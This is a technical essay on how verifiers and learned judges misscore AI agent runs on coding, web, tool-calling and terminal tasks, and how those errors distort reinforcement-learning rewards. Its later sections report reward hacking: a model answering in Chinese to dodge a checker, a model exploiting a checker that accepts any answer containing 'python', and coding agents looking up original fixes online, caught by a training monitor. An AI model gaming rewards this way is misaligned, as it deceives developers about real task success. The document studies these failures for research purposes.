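When a person reviews every patch, a verifier can save time by removing those that are unlikely to be useful. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) proposes a policy that uses two language models to reduce the number of such patches in automated program repair. Abstaining and validating require different information, because a system can decline a bug that looks too hard before attempting a repair but can judge a patch only after the agent has written it. Declining hard bugs may raise the success rate of the patches that reviewers see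 without making the system better at recognising a correct patch.

We can estimate what a filter would do with 100 real segments from the precision and recall of Wang and colleagues' critic on such segments.

| | Successful | Unsuccessful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Shown to reviewers | 47 | 31 | 78 |
| Removed | 7 | 15 | 22 |

Reviewers would have 22% less to read, but they would miss seven good segments, and 40% of the segments they saw would still be unsuccessful, down from 46%. All these segments had already reached a pull request, so a filter applied earlier might receive more bad work and remove more of it.

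Whether a patch is worth reviewing depends on how long the review takes and how much time a correct patch saves. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and a correct patch saves a programmer two hours. Reviewing a patch then saves time on average if its chance of being correct is above 20 ÷ 120, or about 0.17. A threshold of 0.5 would hide many patches worth reading. The break-even point is higher if reviewers sometimes approve faulty patches, because the harm from those mistakes also has to be counted.

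## Scoring tool calls, web tasks and terminal work

A coding agent leaves a patch that anyone can read and test. An agent that issues refunds, shops on websites or administers a machine changes a database, an account or files, and the transcript may not show whether the change is right. A verifier that reads only the transcript can therefore accept runs that achieved nothing. Several sequences of actions can also lead to the same correct result, so a check that expects one sequence rejects many valid runs.

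### One refund, scored three ways

Suppose a customer returns a lamp and asks for a refund to the original card. A benchmark lists four reference calls: confirm the customer's identity, look up the order, issue the refund and send a receipt. The shop's policy requires the identity check before the refund, but the order lookup can come at any point before the refund. An agent looks up the order first, then confirms the customer's identity, issues the refund and sends the receipt.

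This correct run scores 0 if the verifier requires an exact match with the reference sequence, and 2/4, or 0.5, if it counts the calls in the right position. The run scores 1 if the verifier ignores order, but so would a run that issued the refund before checking the requester's identity.

The table compares an exact match with a check of the final state and a learned judge that reads the transcript and the policy.

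| Run | Matches the reference calls | Final state | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order before confirming identity | No | Correct | Should accept |
| Makes the reference calls, but the bank later declines the refund | Yes | Wrong | Will probably accept, because the transcript looks fine |
| Never confirms identity | No | Correct | Should reject |
| Finds that the card has expired and gives store credit, with the customer's consent | No | Differs from the expected state | May accept |

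A state check handles the reordered calls well, but it misses the skipped identity check and rejects the store credit, which its writers hadn't planned for. The judge can take both into account, but it can't verify what happened at the bank.

### Rules and judges on web tasks

Web benchmarks have the same problem, and *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measures it. It contains 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, and six experts labelled whether each run had succeeded. On a subset with two labels per run, the experts agreed 89.3% of the time. The table compares the benchmarks' own rules and several language-model judges with the experts' labels.

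| Evaluator | Precision | Correct runs rejected | Failed runs accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' rules | 83.8% | 44% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 17% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 18% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 10% | 19% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 18% | 28% |

The last column is an estimate from precision, recall and the base rate. Rosset and colleagues count 356 successes (27%) in the full collection, and the estimate assumes the same success rate in the part used for testing.

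The rules rejected nearly half of the successful runs. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence, and the rule marked the run as failed because it accepted only those three words.

These false rejections also reversed the order of two agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping, forum and other sites. The experts credited the GPT-4o agent with 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent with 33.3%. Under the rules, they scored 25.6% and 29.5%.

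The rules are more reliable than the GPT-4o judge when they accept a run, but a rejection by the rules is weaker evidence of failure than one by the judge. By the same estimate, the rules are about 2.2 times as likely to reject a failed run as a successful one, and the judge is about 5 times as likely.

Many of the judge's mistakes came from relying on the agent's account. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

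Expert labels also depend on how strictly the experts read a task. An annotator working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts had labelled successful and counted eight as failures. In one of these, the task required an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a phone screenshot.

### Stricter verifiers for computer use

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, rarely accepts a failed run but rejects about a third of successful ones. The judges of 2025 made the opposite kind of error, accepting failed runs.

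It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. The verifier returns a yes or no for the outcome and a separate process score:

process score = points earned ÷ points available on the criteria that apply

A failed outcome doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. An agent can get full process points and still fail on outcome if it reaches the right product but can't log in because it has no password.

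Badly chosen criteria can lower the score of a good run. In one task, an agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify. An early version of the verifier also included criteria for ticket information and web links, which the user hadn't requested, and the run scored 5 points out of 9, or 0.56. Without those criteria, it scored 5 out of 6, or 0.83.

Rosset and colleagues compared their finished verifier with two older ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of labelled runs. They also ran the older verifiers with GPT-5.2, the newer model that their own verifier used. FA and FR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates for outcomes.

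| Verifier | Model | FA, 140 runs | FR, 140 runs | FA, 106 runs | FR, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The newer model made both older verifiers stricter. This made WebJudge's rejections less informative, as their likelihood ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.6 on the larger set and from 5.0 to 2.6 on the smaller one. A developer who upgrades the model behind a verifier may therefore need to give its rejections less weight.

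The Universal Verifier's errors also depended on which model it used. With the same criteria, GPT-5.1 rejected 14% of successful runs and accepted 12% of failed ones, while GPT-5.2 rejected 28% of successful runs and accepted no failed ones.

Both sets of labels favour the Universal Verifier. Its designer used the 140 runs to refine it over 32 experiments. Annotators revised the labels for the 106 runs after seeing the verifier's reasoning, and the revisions lowered its measured false rejection rate.

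A verifier can also inspect the machine instead of relying only on screenshots. *Agentic Reward Modeling* presents VAGEN, a verifier that starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these don't show whether the agent completed the task, VAGEN looks at earlier screenshots, and then runs commands or operates the computer itself. This lets it check a saved setting or a background process that no screenshot shows.

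The next table compares VAGEN with three other methods on OSWorld-Verified, the benchmark of desktop tasks, using human-corrected labels. All four methods used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The false acceptance rates are estimates from the published precision and recall.

| Evidence | FR, Claude's runs | FA, Claude's runs (estimate) | FR, a weaker agent's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 27% | 23% | 47% |
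| Last 15 screenshots | 12% | 25% | 21% |
| Mainly an inspection of the machine | 9% | 19% | 18% |
| The run's record, then an inspection if needed (VAGEN) | 5% | 11% | 10% |

The benchmark's own scripts rejected 34 of the roughly 236 successful runs by Claude, or 14%. In one rejected run, the agent had changed the Chrome browser's language to Korean with commands instead of through the settings menu. In another, the task asked for a new column in a table without specifying where. The agent used column D, but the script checked only column C.

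VAGEN's extra accuracy takes time, as it needed an average of 17.4 steps to check a run, compared with the 28.5 steps Claude took to attempt the task. Inspection can also alter the evidence, so the paper recommends running such verifiers in a restricted environment.

Some studies report only an overall agreement rate. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which uses a model to filter computer-use runs for training, people agreed with the verifier on 87 of 100 runs. From that figure alone, a developer can't tell how many of the other 13 were good runs that the verifier rejected and how many were bad runs that it accepted.

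### Sensible commands, failed tasks

In terminal work, a verifier can read the output of every command, but that output may reveal little about the task's outcome. *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model does most of the work and hands risky steps to a larger one. A verifier scores each proposed action from 0 to 1, and the system uses these scores to help decide when to switch to the larger model.

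| Tasks | Mean score, steps in successful runs | Mean score, steps in failed runs | AUC for whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, short Python functions | 0.620 | 0.336 | 0.856 |
| TextWorld, simulated household tasks | about 0.63 | about 0.51 | about 0.78 |
| TerminalBench | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.508 |

These verifiers are hand-written scoring rules, not trained models. The Python verifier runs the code on a quick test, so its score partly measures whether the answer works. The terminal verifier bases its score on the type of command the agent used and on signs in the output such as "all tests passed" or "command not found". Hemadri and colleagues expected the weak result on terminal tasks because each score rates the quality of one command, not the outcome of the run.

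Under their formulas, an average can mislead. A test command scores 0.15 + 0.85s, where s, the rating of the output, is about 0.12 for an error and 0.95 for a clear pass. Suppose an agent runs a project's full test suite six times while fixing a fault. The first five runs fail and score 0.25 each. The sixth passes and scores 0.96, and declaring the task complete scores 0.91. The average of these seven scores is 0.45, leaving out other steps and penalties for repetition.

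One agent tests its work properly and uncovers its own mistakes. A second agent writes one easy test that misses the main requirement, and when the test passes, it declares the task complete. The second agent's average score is 0.94. The first agent's average is lower because its tests exposed mistakes, even though the scores for individual commands are reasonable. Failed commands are often a normal part of finding a fault in a terminal, and a clean output shows only that a command worked, not that it was the right one.

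The AUC of 0.508 applies to this set of rules and to averaging. Language-model verifiers that read whole runs have helped to choose between Terminal-Bench attempts. The step scores may also be useful when combined with other signals. When Hemadri and colleagues removed them from the handover decision for one small model, success on terminal tasks fell from 95.7% to 90.6%. But the share of steps handed to the larger model also fell, from 16.3% to 2.2%, which could account for much of the loss.

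### Judges written by the agent's own model

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes tool-calling agents whose own model writes their verifier. The model reads the public policy and the tool descriptions, then writes one to three judges, a rule for combining their scores and a pass threshold. After each attempt, software reads the relevant records back from the database or apps, so the judges can compare the agent's claims with the resulting state.

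If an attempt fails, the agent tries once more with feedback. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores at least 0.30 higher, which makes it less likely that a correct first attempt is replaced after being wrongly rejected.

The researchers tested this in five settings: airline, retail and telecom customer service from τ²-bench, and two sets of tasks from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps. They simulated an expert who labeled ten runs in each setting. They used six of the labels to find possible changes to the choice of judges, the way the judges' scores combine or the threshold, and the other four to decide whether to accept those changes.

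The labels changed the verifier only in the retail setting, where the procedure dropped a judge that checked compliance with the policy. Agreement with the deciding labels rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. Those percentages look like four and five out of six attempts, so the decision may have depended on a single attempt. In the airline setting, the proposed change would have reduced agreement, and in the other three settings the original verifier already agreed with every deciding label. None of the five thresholds changed.

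Asgari and colleagues report that calibrated verifiers raised task success by 2.0 percentage points compared with newly written ones. The gain was 3.2 points on AppWorld, where the labels had changed nothing, and 0.8 points on τ²-bench. Most of the overall gain therefore can't come from changes the labels made. The study compared one fixed verifier with newly written ones that differed from repeat to repeat, so chance or differences between verifier designs are more likely explanations.

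The next table gives the error rates of the verifiers after calibration, measured against the benchmarks' own checks.

| Setting | Success, first attempt | Failed attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected | Gain from retrying, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62.5% | 39% | 26% | +1.5 |
| Retail | 83.2% | 53% | 25% | +1.0 |
| Telecom | 75.0% | 13% | 23% | +4.6 |
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 89.3% | 29% | 23% | +1.5 |

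The false rejection rates are almost the same in telecom and retail, but a rejected first attempt is more likely to have failed in telecom. A little over half of the rejected first attempts in telecom had probably failed. In retail, only about a quarter had failed, because the agent succeeds more often and the verifier misses more failures. Most retail retries therefore repeated work that was already correct.

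These judges are prompted models, as was the tool-use verifier in *ARE*. A reward model trained on tool calls could have quite different error rates.

### Where the thresholds come from

Many of these studies use labelled runs to measure a verifier's errors, but few use them to choose its threshold.

| Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|
| 0.8 for the process score of Rosset and colleagues | Convention |
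| 4 out of 5 for NNetNav | Convention, kept from the original version |
| 0.85 or 0.99 for the judges of Asgari and colleagues | Written by the agent's model and unchanged after ten labels |
| A margin of 0.30 for replacing a first attempt | Set by the researchers, who used 0.15 in another experiment |
| Failure risk at which Hemadri and colleagues hand a step to the larger model | Chosen on validation runs with known outcomes |
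| *E-valuator*'s thresholds for tool-calling agents | Computed from the scores of correct runs |

Whether a run passes the 0.8 threshold depends partly on who scores it. Two annotators scoring the same run differed by 0.21 on average, so one could give 0.85 and the other 0.64. The result also depends on the criteria used. Removing the unrequested criteria moved the concert run from well below the threshold to just above it.

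For the handover decision, Hemadri and colleagues also derive an ideal threshold from costs:

threshold = (cost of a large-model step − cost of a small-model step) ÷ cost of a missed failure

If those costs are 50, 1 and 100 units, the system should hand over a step when the estimated risk of failure is at least 0.49. This rule depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate, which had an expected calibration error of 0.162 on terminal tasks.

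Ten labelled runs are too few to set a strict limit on false rejections. Even if all ten were correct and none were used to design the verifier, the strictest limit that *E-valuator*'s binomial rule could support would still allow about one in three correct runs to be rejected.

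## What false low scores do when the score is a training reward

When a developer uses scores to select or filter runs, a false low score affects one run, but in training it changes the agent by making the actions in that run less likely. The harm depends mainly on whether false low scores are spread randomly across correct runs or concentrated on a particular kind.

### From scores to training signals

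Group-relative training, which compares an agent's attempts at the same task, turns each attempt's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. Some versions leave out the division.

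If every attempt at a task gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that pass-or-fail tests cause this whenever all the attempts pass or all fail, even if some involved much better debugging than others. A learned score can distinguish such attempts, which is a good reason to use one alongside the tests.

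### Random errors

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0, with false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate b. Its errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a run is correct. A correct run then gets an average reward of 1 − b and an incorrect run gets a. If a share p of the runs in a large group are correct, the group's average reward is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. Subtracting this from each run's average reward gives:

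- correct run: (1 − p) × (1 − a − b)
- incorrect run: −p × (1 − a − b)

If a group's share of correct runs is p, a perfect verifier would give correct runs an advantage (score minus the group average) of 1 − p and incorrect runs −p. Random errors multiply these average advantages by 1 − a − b, where a is the false acceptance rate and b is the false rejection rate. The direction of the signal stays the same as long as a + b is less than 1. With a false acceptance rate of 0.1 and a false rejection rate of 0.3, 60% of the signal remains. If half the runs are correct, their average advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

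In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. For the same error rates, a large group keeps about 61% of the signal when half the runs are correct, 49% when a tenth are correct and 38% when nine-tenths are correct.

The quantity 1 − a − b is called Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a theory in which training drives out incorrect answers when the index is positive, drifts when it is zero, and makes incorrect answers more common when it is negative. Rosset and colleagues' web verifier had error rates of 0.08 and 0.31 on one set of runs, so it would leave 61% of the signal if its errors were random. On the same assumption, the retail judges in Asgari and colleagues' study, with rates of 0.53 and 0.25, would leave 22%.

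Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves an index of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting index of 0.4. Slower learning can also mean a worse final model if the developer stops training after a fixed number of steps.

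In code-generation experiments with an index of 0.3, false acceptances lowered a model's score slightly more than false rejections did. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

### A group of four

A verifier that gives low scores to unusual approaches makes systematic errors. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task. Two are correct, take a familiar approach and score 0.9 each. The third is correct but unusual, the fourth is wrong, and both score 0.2. The average score is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.35.

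| Run | Advantage with correct rewards | Score | Advantage with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correct | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.00 |
| Familiar, correct | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.00 |
| Unusual, correct | +0.58 | 0.2 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | 0.2 | −1.00 |

When a verifier gives a correct but unusual run the same low score as a wrong one, training discourages both equally. If these errors were random, they would fall on different correct runs and their effect would average out. But the verifier gives the same unusual approach a low score every time, so the agent learns to avoid it.

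Training can push harder against a correct but low-scored approach as that approach becomes rarer. Suppose all 16 runs in a group are correct, but the verifier gives 15 familiar ones 0.9 and one unusual one 0.2. The unusual run's advantage is then −3.87. With correct rewards, every run would have an advantage of zero, because all 16 succeeded.

False low scores for an unusual approach may not reduce the agent's success rate at first, since it can still solve the same tasks in a familiar way. The success rate suffers on tasks where only the unusual approach works. If the verifier gives 0.2 to every attempt at such a task, right or wrong, the agent gets no signal to learn from.

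*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added systematic errors to the rewards for a simple task. Training could slow, level off or collapse, and neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index was a good predictor of which would happen. In Gupta and Joshi's account of these experiments, false rejections across a whole domain made learning level off. A model can also learn to avoid the error. When a checker rejected answers in English, the model began answering in Chinese. A coding agent might similarly learn to write confident comments if the verifier gives low scores to cautious ones, though that is a guess.

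False acceptances can do more damage than false rejections because training can teach a model to produce them. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training without this error.

Not every persistent error has this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one small coding model with weak tests that accepted the same wrong programs every time, and another with stricter tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the model trained with stricter tests did only 0.20 points better on new tasks. The wrong programs didn't become more common, which suggests that the model wasn't learning to exploit the weak tests. An audit confirmed that about 48% of the programs on which the two sets of tests disagreed were wrong, so the stricter tests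 may have rejected some correct ones.

### Training a coding agent with SWE-RM

Shum and colleagues used SWE-RM's score s, which lies between 0 and 1, together with the result of the tests:

- reward = 1 + s if the patch resolves the issue
- reward = −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish
- reward = s otherwise

A 30-billion-parameter model was trained with 16 attempts per task, using test results, the verifier's score or both as the reward. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task, it solved 54.8% of the 500 tasks when trained with both and 51.8% when trained with tests alone, a difference of 15 tasks. With the score alone, the model improved faster at first than with tests alone but did less well later, probably because some of the scores were wrong.

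They also trained a model with scores from a poorly calibrated verifier. The table gives success rates on four other benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
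| Poorly calibrated verifier alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The fair comparison is between the two rewards that used only a score, and training with SWE-RM gave far better results on all four benchmarks. But the verifiers differed in more than calibration. The poorly calibrated one had a lower AUC and was trained on 5,000 runs, all from one agent and one collection of tasks, with two incorrect runs for every correct one. SWE-RM was trained on far more runs, by several agents on several collections. Any of these differences could have harmed training.

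### What the tests protect

If the tests in the group of four are right, the combined rewards are 1.9, 1.9, 1.2 and 0.2, with an average of 1.3. The unusual correct run, at 1.2, is still just below average, but adding the tests removes most of the error. Its advantage is −0.14, compared with −1.00 for the score alone. The wrong run's advantage is −1.58.

Halving the score's weight would change the rewards to 1.45, 1.45, 1.1 and 0.1, which would put the unusual run slightly above the average of 1.025.

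This protection disappears when every attempt passes. Suppose the fourth run is also correct and scores 0.9. The rewards are now 1.9, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.9, and the unusual run's advantage is −1.73, the same as it would be without the tests, because they add the same amount to every reward. Lowering the weight of the score doesn't help, because the differences between rewards and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor. A developer could avoid the problem by ignoring the score in groups where every attempt passes, but would lose the extra signal the score was meant to provide.

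The tests also don't protect the unusual patch if they reject it, for example because it uses a different function name. In the original group, its reward would then be 0.2 and its advantage −1.00. A verifier that recognised the patch as correct and scored it 0.9 would raise its advantage to −0.45. Combining tests with a verifier works best when the two make different mistakes.

### Does calibration make training unbiased?

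Shum and colleagues argue that a calibrated score gives the same average update as the true outcome. Let g be the change to the model that would make a particular run more likely, r the run's score, and c its true outcome, 1 or 0. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the update from scores is the average of r × g, and the ideal update is the average of c × g. If the verifier is calibrated, the average of c among runs with score r is r, so the paper concludes that the two updates are equal.

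Even when scores are calibrated, training on them can produce a different update from training on whether each run is correct. Suppose 100 runs score 0.2, of which 20 are correct and unusual and 80 are wrong, so the score is calibrated. The ideal update gives a weight of 1 to each correct run and 0 to each wrong one, while the update from scores gives 0.2 to all 100. The weights add up to 20 in both cases, but in the second case 16 of the 20 goes to wrong runs. The updates are equal only if the correct and wrong runs would change the model in the same way on average, and there is little reason to expect that when they take different approaches.

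A constant score equal to the agent's success rate is a simpler counterexample. It is perfectly calibrated, but in group-relative training every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing. With the basic method, the agent also learns nothing on average, because no update can make all of a model's possible runs more likely at once.

Poor calibration can also be harmless. If a verifier's scores are all 0.3 too low, the group's average is also 0.3 too low, and the advantages don't change. Halving every score has no effect either when the score is the only reward, because it halves both the differences from the average and the standard deviation. If the ten invented runs in the first section were attempts at one task, training would be the same with the original scores and the halved ones, despite the difference in calibration.

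In the basic method, halving a calibrated verifier's scores cuts the variance of the updates to a quarter. This is a counterexample to the paper's claim that miscalibration always makes updates more variable.

A narrower version of the argument holds. The average update in the basic method is right if the score matches the chance of success for each kind of run that training can make more or less likely. The verifier must therefore be calibrated for unusual runs as well as for runs in general. Miscalibration also matters when it differs between attempts at the same task, because it changes how strongly training reinforces or discourages each one.

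Shum and colleagues' points about ranking are stronger. When a wrong run gets the highest score in its group, training pushes hardest towards that run, and every misordered pair gives a wrong run more reward than a correct one. But group-relative training never compares runs from different tasks, so a developer choosing a verifier for training would learn more from its AUC within each task than from a pooled AUC. The scores it gives to different kinds of correct run would also help.

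### False rejections in mathematics

The clearest measurements of how false rejections harm training come from mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a checker that uses fixed rules to compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. Two language models reviewed 226,000 answers that the checker had rejected and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the answers judged correct by hand and disagreed with the models on one. The most common causes of false rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

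During training, about 20% of all answers were correct but rejected.

Early in training, the checker marked all eight attempts wrong on about 50% of the problems, but all eight were actually wrong on only 35%. On the other 15%, the model had solved the problem at least once but got no signal from it. These were often hard problems, where a rare success is especially useful for learning.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to recheck rejected answers. Using TinyV added 6% overhead to training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with and without it.

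| Test set | Rules alone | Rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are hard to check | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the kinds of problems that the rules handled badly. Xu, Li and colleagues had also chosen training problems on which the checker was known to reject correct answers, so training on a typical set of problems would probably produce a smaller improvement.

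A developer could use the same two-stage design for coding agents by sending low-scoring runs to a slower verifier. The second check would be harder, though, because that verifier would have no reference answer to compare with the patch.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a verifier is wrong can try to correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their "backward" correction replaces each reward with:

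(reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, an accepted run gets 1.5 and a rejected run gets −0.17. A correct run, accepted 70% of the time, then averages 1, and an incorrect run averages 0, as they should.

Group-relative training would undo this correction, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as without it. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and use the corrected value directly in the update.

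Their "forward" correction needs only the false rejection rate, b. It gives accepted runs a weight of b and rejected runs a weight of b − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 in this example. If the errors are random, correct runs have an average weight of 0 and incorrect runs −0.6. Training then makes incorrect runs less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones. The researchers estimated b during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to TinyV.

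This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points for four models when the errors were real ones made by a rule-based mathematics checker. A harsher test used artificial errors, with a false acceptance rate of 0.2 and a false rejection rate of 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the answer's format. The model averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, and 31.2% and 31.9% after training with the two corrections.

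Even in the worst format, the verifier was more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. The correction does much worse if the verifier always rejects one approach. Suppose b is again 0.3, but this time because 30% of correct runs are unusual and the verifier rejects them all.

| Run | Accepted | Average weight, forward correction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correct | 100% | +0.3 |
| Unusual, correct | 0% | −0.7 |
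| Wrong | 10% | −0.6 |

Correct runs still have an average weight of 0, but training now pushes unusual correct runs down slightly harder than wrong runs. The developer knows the overall error rate exactly, but this doesn't help because the correction doesn't identify which rejections are mistaken. Gupta and Joshi cite a real failure of this general kind, in which the forward correction failed even with the true error rates when wrong reference answers followed the model's typical mistakes.

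### Learning only from rejections or acceptances

If one of a verifier's two verdicts is much more reliable than the other, a developer can train on that verdict alone. Xu and colleagues (not the TinyV team), who measured the rejections of olympiad solutions discussed earlier, train only on rejections. Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization, makes rejected answers less likely and doesn't directly reward accepted ones. This penalty fades once an answer is less likely than it was under the original model. It is also proportional to the share of accepted answers in the group, so a group with no accepted answers has no effect.

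The method did well when a model had many attempts. With Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the results were as follows.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | At least one of 16 correct | At least one of 512 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary group-relative training | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Rejections only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Ordinary training was much better than training on rejections when the model had a single attempt. Training on rejections kept the model's answers more varied, which is useful only if something can pick out the correct one.

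The method assumes that rejected answers are wrong. That is safe in this experiment, where the verdict comes from a test that every correct program must pass. The method is poorly suited to a verifier that gives low scores to unusual correct runs. In the group of four, a threshold of 0.5 would reject both runs that scored 0.2, and the method would treat the correct one as a mistake. If those two runs were the only attempts, the method would do no harm, because the group would have no accepted run.

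A developer can take the opposite approach with a strict verifier whose acceptances are reliable, such as Nebius' strict critic, and train the agent to imitate only the accepted runs. A false rejection then removes one useful example, but training doesn't directly push the agent away from that run. Training still favours the familiar approach, since only familiar runs are left to imitate.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used this kind of filtering for web development. A judge tried out each generated page in a browser, and the team trained a model on the best of four attempts. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This result shows that filtered examples can help, but it doesn't show how many good pages the judge rejected.

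### Rewards that wear out

A verifier that is accurate at the start of training may become less accurate as the agent changes. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward remains effective as an agent improves. A learned reward model is a fixed, simplified substitute for what users want, and a stronger agent finds more of the places where the two differ. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the usual sign of this is that the average reward rises while performance on the real task falls.

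The Qwen Team found that, even with executable tests, some agents learned to look up the original fix online instead of working it out. The team added a monitor that penalised suspicious actions and updated its list of warning signs throughout training. The table gives averages over three coding benchmarks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
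| Passed the tests, flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, but far more of the passes appeared legitimate. These figures count every flagged run as a failure, so we can't tell from them whether the monitor also penalised legitimate work, such as reading a project's web page for documentation. Such a penalty would be another kind of false low score, and the agent would learn to avoid the harmless action.

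The team also tried to remove tasks whose tests didn't match their descriptions, because such tests penalise correct work. Its best automatic reviewer approved 87% of the well-matched tasks, and 76% of the tasks it approved were well matched. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

False rejections by a learned verifier may also become more common as an agent takes on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the verifier's false acceptance rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. These measurements weren't made during training, so they only suggest what might happen there. For coding agents, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026)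 reports that learned critics of unfinished runs can be sensitive to a change of agent or of the software around it.

An agent may also find approaches that weren't in the verifier's training data. If these score low, training will suppress them before they become common enough for anyone to notice. Average reward doesn't show this, because it rises as the agent returns to familiar approaches.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of success alongside the reward. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model. A developer training a coding agent would need to label a sample of low-scoring runs at each stage, because high-scoring runs contain no false rejections.

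Occasional trusted rewards can also help. In the controlled experiments with systematic errors, a correct reward on every tenth step made a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing collapse required a correct reward on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the answers that triggered the error.
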